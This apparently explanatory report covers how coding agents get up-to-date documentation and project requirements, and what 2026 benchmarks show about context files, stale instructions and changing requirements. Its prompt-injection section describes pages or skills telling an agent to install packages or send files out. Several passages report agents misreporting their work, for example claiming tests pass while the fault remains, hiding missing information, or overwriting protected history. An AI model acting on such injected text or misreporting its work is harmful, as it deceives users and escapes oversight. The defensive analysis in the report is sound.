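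Modern Web Guidance, a skill backed by Google's Chrome team, tries to correct this. Anthropic's *Modern Web Guidance* lists 102 browser features and 129 common uses that the skill covers. freeCodeCamp's *How to Stop Your AI Coding Agent from Writing Outdated Code* explains that the agent invokes the skill, searches a local collection of guides and loads the one that matches. It also reports a gain of 37 percentage points in following modern practices in early tests, though this measures style more than correctness.

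The process depends on the agent invoking the skill, so the developers wrote the skill's description to encourage this. The version in Cursor's *Modern Web Guidance* includes the words "MANDATORY: Execute FIRST" and an instruction not to skip it. This may well work for one skill, but if many skills had the same instruction, an agent would have no good way to choose between them.

A site whose visitors use old browsers may still need older code, so the skill distinguishes widely available features from those that need a fallback. The agent can apply that distinction correctly only if the project states which browsers it supports.

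### Documentation servers and web search

A documentation server is an online service that an agent can query through a tool. Upstash's Context7 covers many public libraries, and Google's Developer Knowledge server covers Google's documentation. A server can provide pages newer than anything on the user's computer, and the agent loads only what it requests, but it still has to make the request. Google Chrome's *Get started with Modern Web Guidance* recommends installing a separate skill alongside Google's server to teach the agent when to search it. That may help, but the agent can also fail to use the skill.

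Open web search covers the most material but gives the least control over the results. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes agents that needed details of a library's source code but got user documentation instead, and didn't recognize that it was insufficient. Other searches returned authoritative pages that shared a few words with the request but were unrelated to it. For a library the project has already installed, web search makes more sense as a second step, for example when an error message doesn't appear in the local documentation.

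The main differences between the methods are these:

| Method | What has to happen | Freshness | Context used | Exposure to bad text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index in AGENTS.md with local files | The agent opens a file from a list it always has | Right for one version; needs replacing after an upgrade | About 8 KB for Next.js, plus pages opened | Low if the files come from the library's maintainers |
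| Documentation in the package, with an instruction in AGENTS.md | The agent follows the instruction and finds the page | Changes with the installed version | A few sentences, plus pages opened | About the same as installing the library |
| Skill | The agent chooses it from its description | As recent as its last update | A short description, plus whatever it loads | Depends on its author; it may also contain programs |
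| Documentation server | The agent calls a tool and asks for the right version | Can be very recent | The tool's description, plus results | Depends on the operator and its sources |
| Open web search | The agent searches and picks a good page | Newest pages, often for another version | Results can be long | Highest, since anyone can publish a page |

For a library that a project uses every day, local documentation and a standing instruction are the best starting point. The evidence for this comes mainly from one framework's maker, but the method takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Indexes for twenty libraries are harder to justify, because at 8 KB each they would take up 160 KB of context even when the task needed none of them. A server or a skill is reasonable for libraries that come up only occasionally.

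### Wrong and malicious documentation

An agent that trusts documentation more will also make more mistakes when the documentation is wrong. The AGENTS.md text for agents in Next.js 16.2 included the statement "the docs are the source of truth", which is sensible only if the pages match the installed version. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an outdated instruction gave Claude Code a test command for a folder that no longer existed. In 64 of 80 runs, the agent made at least one call that ran no tests, and the program didn't flag it as an error. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but they didn't reliably tell the user that the instruction was wrong.

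Documentation can also contain malicious instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A model receives documentation in the same context as the user's request, with no firm boundary between reference material and instructions. An agent may therefore follow instructions on a page to install a certain package or send a file to an outside address. A skill creates more exposure than a page of documentation because it is meant to instruct the agent and can include programs to run. Skills are also hard to vet at the current rate of publication. Lee and colleagues cite a marketplace that grew from 2,179 to 40,285 listings in 20 days, and one in which 46.3% of listings shared a name with another.

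Documentation inside a package adds relatively little risk, since anyone who could tamper with it could usually tamper with the library's code too. A team should still review changes to AGENTS.md, including those a tool makes automatically, as carefully as changes to the program. Keeping a reviewed copy of a skill at a fixed version is safer than accepting every update. A documentation server should have a known operator and clear sources.

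None of these precautions will catch every bad page, so the agent's permissions matter more. The office's agent can run in an isolated environment without passwords or private files, and ask a person before it installs a package or sends data to a new address. A malicious page could still lead to bad code, but it would be much less likely to do damage before someone reviewed that code.

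## Writing down the project's current requirements for the model

The weather office's staff decided to leave an hour out of the count when a sensor fails. An agent can't learn this from library documentation, so the staff have to write it down where the agent will read it, and update it when they change their minds.

### Where a project can keep its decisions

The most direct place to write requirements for the model is an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, also called a context file. A specification, which describes what the software must do, is usually longer. An issue tracker holds bug reports, requested changes and the discussion of each. A decision record is a short document about a single decision. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), software teams record a design decision along with its context, its consequences and a status (proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded). Teams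 keep superseded records instead of deleting them.

Some agents also keep notes from earlier sessions in a memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, describes several designs. Gemini CLI has a tool that appends notes to its context file, GEMINI.md. Codex CLI uses one model to extract memories from recent sessions and another to merge them, and it removes stale memories.

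| Place | Who usually updates it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Context file | Developers, sometimes with an agent's help | At the start of every session |
| Specification | Whoever is responsible for the requirements | When someone points to it or the agent finds it |
| Issue tracker | Users, developers and managers | When someone pastes in an issue or the agent fetches it |
| Decision record | The people who made the decision | When someone points to it or the agent finds it |
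| Agent's memory | The agent or a background program | At the start of a session, or when it searches |

The agent receives a rule in the context file even if nobody remembers to mention it, but it may not receive one in an issue thread, which may also contain proposals that nobody adopted. Of these places, only memory can change without a person editing it.

### What context files did for success and cost

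In February 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a large test of whether context files help agents complete tasks. From 5,694 pull requests (changes that developers propose for a project), they selected 138 tasks in 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. A language model wrote a detailed description of each task and tests to check the result, and the researchers reviewed both. They also used the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which come from 11 popular projects without context files.

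Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once in each condition. The conditions were no context file, a file that the agent generated with its own setup command and, for the 138 tasks, the developers' file. These are the success rates on the 138 tasks:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
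| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, a difference that chance would produce about one time in five. Generated files lowered it by about two points on the same benchmark and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, and both differences could easily be chance. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points (p = 0.038), which the paper reports as a relative gain of 7%. Most of the benefit from developers' files went to Qwen, the weakest model, and without it the average gain is half a point.

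Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the other tasks, while the developers' files raised it by about 19%. The extra cost came largely from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and searched and read more files. When a context file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. Eight of the twelve developers' files described the project's layout, but such descriptions didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

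The study has an important limitation for projects with unwritten requirements, because its task descriptions were precise enough to test and so already answered many of the questions that a context file might. Gloaguen and colleagues also rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same detailed style. Without any context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct fix and may have revealed part of it, despite instructions not to. Even so, a gain of 14 to 17 points suggests that stating clearly what the task requires helps much more than describing the project in general terms.

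### A smaller study with newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison in July with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. It used 17 tasks from three Python projects, 15 of which both agents attempted. The agents received no context file, the full file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages that they could open at any time. Each agent ran each of its tasks three times under each condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

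| | No file | Full file | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference. Most tasks were also uninformative, because an agent either always passed or always failed them. For two of the projects, the topic pages held ten to eighteen times as much text as the context file, so using them changed the content as well as the delivery.

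Khatri concluded that when the agent failed but came close, it lacked skill, not information. That may be right for most of these failures. In one task, though, the hidden tests expected the program to renew a login token before it expired, and the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. The agent could equally have been unaware of the requirement, which one sentence in the request might have supplied.

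One line in a context file seemed to change how an agent worked. The file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. The result is tentative because Khatri found it after the experiment and in only a few tasks, and Codex's times didn't change.

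### What is worth writing down

Most context files probably add little because they repeat what the agent can find in the project. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified the contents of 332 context files. About 76% covered testing and 68% architecture, but only about 15% covered security and 15% performance. An agent can usually work out how to run the tests, but not how fast the office needs its chart. The large gain in Vercel's test is compatible with these results because its index of Next.js documentation gave the agent facts that its model hadn't learned.

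This suggests a rule: write down what the agent would otherwise get wrong, and leave out what it would get right anyway.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested part of this idea by deleting each project's documentation and example code after the agent had generated its context file. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average for the three models tested, and did better than the developers' files. Generated files became useful once the agent couldn't get the information elsewhere, although the gain is small and some of it could be due to chance.

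In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They invented four libraries, each with an old and a new version, and asked models to update code from the old version to the new one. Each task had 12 requirements that a program could check. In 154 trials without the change log or the source code, no model met any of the requirements. With both in the prompt, models met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials. In a separate test, the researchers removed some of the eight facts that a task depended on. The agents could do none of the work that needed the missing facts, but they completed the rest.

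Agents don't always stop and ask when a fact is missing. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed all eight facts, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight trials, while GPT-5 in Codex never reported it and produced a wrong result each time. A team whose agent behaves like GPT-5 in Codex has more reason to write its requirements down in advance.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent can't find in the project. This advice is slightly too strict, because an agent can see a convention in the code and still not follow it. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents code that consistently used good practices, such as storing money as whole cents. The agents followed those practices in only 33% of their decisions when they had no written standard, and in 100% when they had one that agreed with the code.

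To check whether a sentence is needed, a team can remove it and give the agent a relevant task in five new sessions. The sentence is probably unnecessary if the agent gets the point right every time, but it should stay if the agent gets it wrong two or more times.

### Agents follow outdated instructions

Agents follow context files closely, which makes the files useful but also makes outdated ones harmful. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a standard that called for the worse practice, the agents used the better one in 0% of their decisions, even though the surrounding code still showed it. In a related set of 39 trials, agents followed the written standard over contradictory code every time.

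In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (October 2026) found much the same with newer models. They built 40 small Python projects where the context file specified one convention and all the code used another, such as `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex then added a feature to each project. The new code matched the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices.

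Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. An agent's report of a conflict is therefore worth reading, but it comes after the agent has written the code.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. Agent software gives the model the context file as a user instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output as a defense against prompt injection. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the file arrived. A more direct test would put the same outdated line in an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool.

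An agent that nearly always follows the written text will be right about as often as the text is. A sentence is therefore worth keeping only if it is current more often than the agent would be right without it. If the agent would guess the office's rule for missing hours correctly 60% of the time, a written rule helps when it is current more than 60% of the time, which is easy to achieve. But if the agent gets a convention right 95% of the time unaided, a sentence about it has to be current more than 95% of the time to help, which is another reason to leave out obvious conventions.

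### How context files go out of date

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on context files from 356 public repositories. In 23% of the repositories, it found at least one reference to a function, file or other piece of code that no longer existed. A manual check confirmed 32 of 50 of these references, so the true share may be lower, though the checker also missed references that developers added later.

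Most individual references to files and folders are correct. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 such mentions in 3,602 context files and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. When a change to the code made a mention outdated, developers or their agents corrected or removed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit (a saved set of changes). The remaining outdated mentions had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

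Old instructions also accumulate. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had edited 59% to 67% of context files more than once, depending on the agent. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any.

These checks work only on text that names something in the code. If the office changes its mind about missing hours, a checker will still accept the old sentence because it names no missing file or function. Nobody has a good estimate of how often context files contain such outdated decisions, and the rate could be much higher than 2.2%.

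### When the code is out of date

Xu and Wu also tested a remedy, adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file that told the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

Xu and Wu's sentence worked because the file was the outdated source in every one of their projects. In a real project, the code may be the outdated source. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that existing code broke 33 of them on the day someone wrote them down. The offending code was usually older than the rule. One project's file had a rule against importing MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it, but the code still imported MUI in 132 places.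 An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions could reasonably decide to add another MUI import.

The office would have the same problem on Thursday. Its program still leaves out missing hours, but the new decision is to fill them in, so an agent that gives the code precedence would keep leaving them out.

What should take precedence depends on the kind of statement. "We use `print` for messages" describes the code, and the agent can check it there. "Fill a missing hour with the last reading" is a decision about what the code should do, so code that disagrees with it may be wrong. A team can narrow the sentence so that existing code takes precedence on style and layout and dated decisions take precedence on behavior, though nobody has tested that version. For a change in progress, Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change,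 as in "New code must not import MUI. Some older pages still do, and we are replacing them."

### Memories that outlive a change

An agent's memory can go wrong in the same way, and people are less likely to notice. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, examined 100 coding sessions from real users. They found 40 probable cases where an agent kept acting on earlier information despite evidence that it no longer applied, and then failed the task, was corrected by the user or made an unsafe change. In their main example, an agent remembers that a branch is unprotected and tries to overwrite its history, although the team has since protected it.

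Correcting the agent in conversation may not be enough, because the old note can return in the next session, and adding a correct note beside the old one may not be enough either. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. When the newest statement appeared with three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

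Both models are small, and the test was harder than following most project notes would be. Many of the outdated statements were true in the real world and the updates were invented, so training made the models more likely to give the old answer. The larger model did much better, and current models may do better still. But the office's old rule could also be the more common choice in public code, and training would then make a model more likely to follow it.

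A change can also invalidate notes that never mention it. Suppose the agent's memory includes "The test for a day with one dead hour expects 23 readings." The staff's new decision makes this wrong, but a search for notes about filling in readings might not find it. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem, and *PACMI* (2026), which cites it, says that agents often fail to recognize such notes as invalid. *PACMI* proposes recording which notes depend on which others, so that a change to one marks its dependents as doubtful. However, it tested this on notes that already had those links, which real notes rarely have.

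When a note describes something the agent can observe, the simplest protection is for the agent to check it before acting. Peng and colleagues built a system that looks up such facts with read-only commands and asks the developer about anything that depends on the developer's intentions. It then saves the correction for later sessions. On 150 test cases with deliberately corrupted notes, the agent was right 93.3% of the time with the system and 38.7% without it. They designed both the system and the cases, so the gain in ordinary use is probably smaller. The practical lesson for the office is to keep requirements in a file that people review, and out of the agent's memory where possible.

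### Two entries in a decision record

Suppose the office keeps its decisions in a file called `decisions.md`, which contains these two lines:

- When a sensor drops out for an hour, leave that hour out of the count.
- When a sensor drops out for an hour, use the last reading before it.

On Thursday, someone asks the agent for the function that prepares yesterday's readings. The agent can see from the file that the staff have considered both treatments, but not which one they want now. The order of the entries is a weak clue, because some teams add new ones at the bottom and others at the top. The project's version history may show which entry is newer, unless someone copied both into the file at once.

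The program leaves out missing hours. The first line may be current, or the second may be current and nobody has changed the program yet. Both lines could also be right, one for the newspaper's chart and the other for the office's archive. As with offices A and B, the agent can't tell from the context, so it should ask.

Now suppose the entries have a few more fields:

| | Entry 4 | Entry 9 |
|---|---|---|
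| Date | March 9, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Status | Superseded | Accepted |
| Applies to | Newspaper chart | Newspaper chart |
| Decision | Leave a missing hour out of the count | Use the last reading before the missing hour |
| Reason | Count only real readings | The newspaper wants all 24 hours |
| Replaces | Nothing | Entry 4 |

The date shows which entry is newer, but a newer entry could still be a proposal or concern a different chart. The status shows which entry is in force, if someone remembered to update the old one. If they forgot and both entries are marked "accepted", the "replaces" field still shows the agent that entry 9 replaced entry 4. The person who writes the new entry fills in this field, so it doesn't depend on a second edit. The "applies to" field shows that both entries are for the same output. *Record Sufficiency* points out that the usual format has no place for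 a decision's scope, so a team has to add one.

The agent can now interpret the code as well. If the function that counts readings dates from April, it follows the March decision and needs to change. The test that expects 23 readings also needs to change because it enforces the old rule. Without the dates, the agent might reasonably have taken that test as proof that the hour should be left out.

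A short program can list the rules in force. It keeps every accepted entry except those that another entry replaces, and it ignores replacements that are only proposals. It must still count a replacement that the office later superseded. For example, if entry 9 replaced entry 4 and entry 15 then replaced entry 9, a program that ignored entry 9 could list entry 4 as in force again.

These fields don't guarantee that the agent will use the right entry. Poikarayil and colleagues told their models how to recognize the newer fact, and the weaker one still chose the old fact more than half the time. Keeping the old entry out of the agent's context is safer. The office can have its program copy only the rules in force into AGENTS.md and leave the full record in a separate file, which the agent opens when it needs the reason for a change. To test this, the staff can send the same request in five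 new sessions and check whether each resulting function returns 24 readings for a day with a dead hour.

The record also has to stay current. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a large study of open-source projects in which many teams started a decision record and soon abandoned it. *Lore* (2026) proposes writing decisions into each commit message, which permanently ties the reason to the change. This preserves the history well, but the agent still has to work out which message contains the latest decision on a subject. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed and the matching specification hasn't. At least twice, its developers had seen outdated documents lead agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

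But the office's change of mind began with a phone call, so at first such a program had no code change to detect. Someone has to write entry 9 when the call ends, before anyone asks the agent for the new function.

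## Working through requirement changes with a coding agent

After the weather office documents its new requirement to fill in missing hours, the agent still has to change a program built around the old rule. It may update one function and overlook another, or fill in the hour correctly but break the chart. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents make such mistakes and how well they recover.

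### How FeatureLoop defines success

FeatureLoop, the benchmark of staged tasks by Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed of these. It has 61 tasks from 34 open-source projects. Each task starts with a request for a feature, and later requests add to it. Tasks have two to eight stages, and 33 of the 61 tasks have only two. Feng and colleagues tested 12 models released or updated between July and September 2026, all in Claude Code.

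A requirement group is a set of related behaviors that the benchmark checks together. If *A*ᵢ stands for the groups that stage *i* introduces, and *Q*ᵢ for all the groups introduced so far, then

*Q*₁ = *A*₁, and *Q*ᵢ₊₁ = *Q*ᵢ ∪ *A*ᵢ₊₁

Requirements therefore accumulate, and none ever leaves the set. For a given state *W* of the code, let *Z*(*g*, *W*) be 1 if the code passes the checks for group *g* and 0 if it doesn't. Let *b*(*W*) be 1 if everything the project could do before the task still works. Stage *i* is complete when

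*C*ᵢ(*W*) = *b*(*W*) × (the product of *Z*(*g*, *W*) over every *g* in *Q*ᵢ) = 1

If any group fails, the product is 0. The agent succeeds at a task with *K* stages only if its final code gives *C*ₖ = 1 for the last stage, *k* = *K*.

### Six stages of a drawing program

One task extends Excalidraw, a browser-based drawing program. The user wants to build diagrams by growing new shapes out of existing ones. The last column simplifies the labels that Feng and colleagues gave each stage.

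| Stage | What the user asks for | Could the agent have expected it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Grow menu on a selected shape, with choices for adding a child shape or converting the shape | Opening request |
| 2 | Choosing a child creates one new shape and an arrow attached at both ends | Yes, the menu implies it |
| 3 | The arrow finds a new route when the user drags either shape | Only weakly |
| 4 | Converting a shape keeps its text, style and arrows | Yes, the menu implies it |
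| 5 | Blur effects, which must also appear in exported images | No |
| 6 | A shape can clip the content above it to its own outline | Only weakly |

At stage 3, the user asks for rerouting, which is a new requirement. If the agent delivers an arrow that stays behind when a shape moves, the user's next message is a correction, because the user is reporting a failure of something already requested. An agent that gets the rerouting right has met the latest request, but *C*₃ is still 0 if new child shapes now appear without an arrow, or if arrows the user drew by hand start to move differently. By stage 6, clipping has to work together with blur and with grown shapes, and converting a shape, which is unrelated to clipping, must still work.

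### How much an agent could anticipate

Of the 147 requirement groups that users add after the first stage, Feng and colleagues judged that 85 depended on new information, 42 followed a direction set by earlier requests, and 20 were in between. For 16 of the 42, the earlier requests also settled the main points of the expected behavior, and building it early carried little risk. These labels are judgments that coding agents drafted and one researcher reviewed, and the final confidence was only medium for 81 of the 147.

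The agents' results fit the labels. Before the user asked, the code already passed in 44 of 179 cases (25%) for the 16 predictable groups, but in only 1 of 956 cases for the 85 groups that needed new information. A better model could raise the first figure but couldn't do much about the second because it would still lack that information, just as no model can tell weather office A from weather office B when both send the same text.

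So users usually had to ask for even the predictable requirements. Once asked, agents met 50% of the remaining predictable requirements in their first response, compared with 77% of the requirements that introduced new information. The agents had already built some of the predictable ones, and those left over were probably harder, which would explain the lower rate. A user waiting for an agent to notice an obvious extension should ask for it.

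### Everything at the start, or in stages

Each model attempted every task in three ways. In the first, the user gave the complete specification at the start and the agent had one session to implement it. In the second, the user revealed the requirements in stages but never reported a failure. In the third, the user also reported failures, and the agent could make up to two corrections at each stage. The starting code and the final checks were the same throughout. These are the success rates for all 12 models and for six of them:

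| Model | Everything at the start | In stages | In stages, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Surprisingly, all 12 models did better when they were given less information at the start. But staging also gave them more turns. On the Excalidraw task, an agent with the full specification gets one response, an agent working in stages gets up to six, and an agent that also receives corrections gets up to 18. Average token use rose from 6.9 million per run to 12.1 million and then 17.8 million, counting text that the model rereads at each step. FeatureLoop has no condition in which the user gives the full specification and then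 simply asks the agent to go over its work five more times, so we can't tell how much of the 11-point gain comes from the staging itself.

Extra tokens alone don't seem to explain the gain from working in stages. DeepSeek V4 Flash used only 24% more tokens in stages than with the full specification, and its success rose by 20 points. GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many tokens in stages and gained 10 points. With 61 tasks per model, each of these gains is uncertain, but the models with the largest increases in tokens didn't generally gain the most. A plausible reason for the rest is that an agent given one request at a time finishes and tests that piece before moving on.

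How the tasks were put together may also matter. Of the 147 later groups, 32 shared only a project or product with the previous request. One task combines checking the modules of a web server with a helper that formats durations, and most developers would split those into two jobs anyway. Staging did not help on the nine TypeScript tasks, where the success rate was 12.0% with the full specification and 10.2% in stages.

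Users can still tell an agent about all the requirements they already know. If the office knows that it wants a new chart, an archive and an email alert, it can describe all three, ask for the chart alone, check it, and then ask for the next one. The agent then has the information it needs to design for later stages, and the work still proceeds in the smaller steps that seem to have helped, although none of the three workflows tested this combination.

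The gain from correction is easier to interpret, but individual cases can mislead. In 119 pairs of runs, a model failed a task given in stages but passed it when corrections were available. In 57 of those pairs, the user sent no correction in the successful run, so that run went better by chance. Chance can also turn a success into a failure, but only 28 pairs changed in that direction, so the net gain of 91 pairs, or 12.4 points, is probably mostly real.

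### Failures after the user has stated the requirement

When a request included new information, agents met the request in their first response in 717 of 927 cases (77.3%). In 76 of those 717, the program failed some other stated requirement, so the whole program was correct in only 69% of the 927 cases.

Of the 733 stages that failed after the first response, only 113 (15.4%) became fully correct within two corrections. The rate is low partly because an unrepaired fault makes every later stage fail too, so an agent that breaks the program at stage 1 of 6 can add six failed stages to the count. Agents recovered from only 14 of the 354 failures in the nine TypeScript tasks, compared with 99 of 379 (26%) in all the other tasks. Each correction also described at most two problems, which may not be enough for a badly broken program.

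A user may care more about whether the whole run succeeds than about any single stage. The agent needed at least one correction in 363 of the 732 runs where correction was available, and 27.5% of those 363 ended in complete success.

Feng and colleagues read all 263 failed runs. In 70, the code was in the right place but did the wrong thing, such as returning results in the wrong order. In 69, the program no longer built or ran, and in 57, the new code existed but the part of the program that the user operates never called it. In 198 of the 263 (75%), the agent either didn't test what the user would do or tested a substitute. One agent tested an internal function for merging data, which worked, but the live service kept its old behavior. Feng and colleagues didn't check successful runs for the same habit, so the 75% doesn't measure how much improved testing would help. The habit explains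 how an agent can report passing tests and leave the user with the same fault.

### Breaking what already worked

The benchmark kept checking requirements after they had passed. Of 642 that passed and had a later check, 73 (11.4%) failed at some later point. At the end of a task, there are on average about four requirement groups. If each of four working requirements had an 11.4% chance of breaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one breaks would be

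1 − (1 − 0.114)⁴ ≈ 0.38

or 38%. But the breaks aren't independent, because requirements share code. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a task on NextChat, a chat program, and then introduced a runtime error while working on the second. The error stayed through the remaining four stages while the agent added profiles and themes to a program that no longer worked. That run alone produced 15 of the 104 regressions that Feng and colleagues recorded with correction available.

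When breaks cluster like this, fewer projects have any break, but those that do tend to lose several features at once. In the extreme case, where all four requirements always break together, the chance of at least one break is 11.4%. The true chance for an average project is probably between 11% and 38%.

Models also vary widely around the average. Grok 4.6 broke 13 of 46 working requirements, which by the same formula gives it a 74% chance of breaking at least one of four. GPT-6 Astra broke none of 57, but it caused two regressions outside that group, so its risk is low but not zero.

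### Whole releases as tasks

FeatureLoop's tasks are small compared with a software release, which can combine dozens of fixes and features. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) turned 48 releases of seven Python projects into tasks. The agent has no internet access and receives the code of one version, the notes for the next version, and the text of any linked discussions, about 2,400 words on average. The developers' own changes touched an average of 21 files, and the agent succeeds only if its code passes every test, an average of 874 per task.

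A 2026 revision of the paper has results for 18 models in two agent programs, OpenHands and SWE-agent. These are five of them:

| Model | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.2% | 39.6% |

Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the best model, although two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI have higher scores with SWE-agent. Those two scores are doubtful. The paper's breakdown of difficulty lists about 64% of the tasks as unsolved by any combination of model and agent program, which leaves about 17 solved tasks, but GLM-4.7's score of 39.6% means it solved 19. The breakdown may be older than the GLM runs. With so few tasks, GPT-5.4's true success rate could plausibly be anything from 15% to 39%, rather than the 25% reported. The results also include no model as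 recent as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do much better.

GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of the tasks here. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulty with sustained reasoning across many files, but the size of a release accounts for some of it even without that difficulty. Tasks that were never solved combined 14.8 proposed changes on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. If an agent got each change right 90% of the time, independently, it would complete 1.7 changes without a mistake about 84% of the time and 14.8 changes about 21% of the time.

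This fits FeatureLoop's result for complete specifications, but SWE-EVO doesn't include a test in which the agent receives the same release one change at a time, which Le and colleagues mention as a possible future test. For now, the results are a good reason not to give an agent a whole release at once and expect it to complete the work.

### Reversed and withdrawn requirements

Since FeatureLoop's requirements only accumulate, it has no equivalent of the office's change of mind. Three other benchmarks from 2026 do.

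In the simplest case, an agent reads about a reversal before it writes any code. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took five tasks and described the final requirements of each in five ways. One description stated them directly. The others gave an old rule and then replaced it, added a temporary rule and then withdrew it, repeated the requirements, or spread them over several messages. Fourteen combinations of model and agent program succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct description and 78.7% on average with the other four.

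Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that, in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct description, it failed with at least one of the other four. In one of these cases, the final rule was that a program must report an error when a required password or key is missing, but the agent kept the behavior required by the earlier rule. However, an agent that fails one run in ten at random would also fail at least one of four runs in 34% of cases (1 − 0.9⁴). The 35 cases are therefore weak evidence that the history itself caused the failures. The equal averages suggest that agents can usually work out which rules are in force, at least when a message explicitly replaces or withdraws an old one.

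Changing code that already follows the old rule appears to be harder. In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 26 tasks of five to fifteen rounds, each with at least one correction and one conflict with an earlier requirement. Each agent kept working on its own code, and the tests covered every requirement still in force. Agents passed 43.2% of early rounds that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected it, and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement, even with four attempts. The difference shrank in later rounds. A recurring failure among mid-ranked models was leaving the superseded behavior in the code.

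Requirement changes are hardest to handle when they arrive while the agent is working. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paused agents partway through a task and saved a copy of everything. Each agent then continued twice from that point, once with no change and once after a change to the code, the tools, the goal or some other part of the task. All 17 systems tested did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of the unchanged continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62.0% and 18.3%.

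These drops are probably larger than they would be if a user openly stated the new requirement, because in some scenarios the agent had to discover the change itself. The scoring was also strict. One run failed even though its code passed the original tests, because the agent hadn't rechecked the current source of information after its last edits and had changed more than it was allowed to. For two of the twelve kinds of change, no system ever succeeded both with and without the change, which suggests that the agents didn't realize what the benchmark required.

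One kind of change resembles the office's situation because it reveals a constraint the user hadn't mentioned before. Claude Fable 5.1 either succeeded both with and without that change or finished before it arrived in 16.2% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 14.9%, and 13 of the 17 systems did so in none.

### Stating the change

The office's message on Thursday should give the new rule, name the rule it replaces, and include a result that anyone can check:

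"On the newspaper chart, fill a missing hour with the last reading before it. This replaces the rule of leaving the hour out. A day with one missing hour must now have 24 readings. The chart must still be ready by six."

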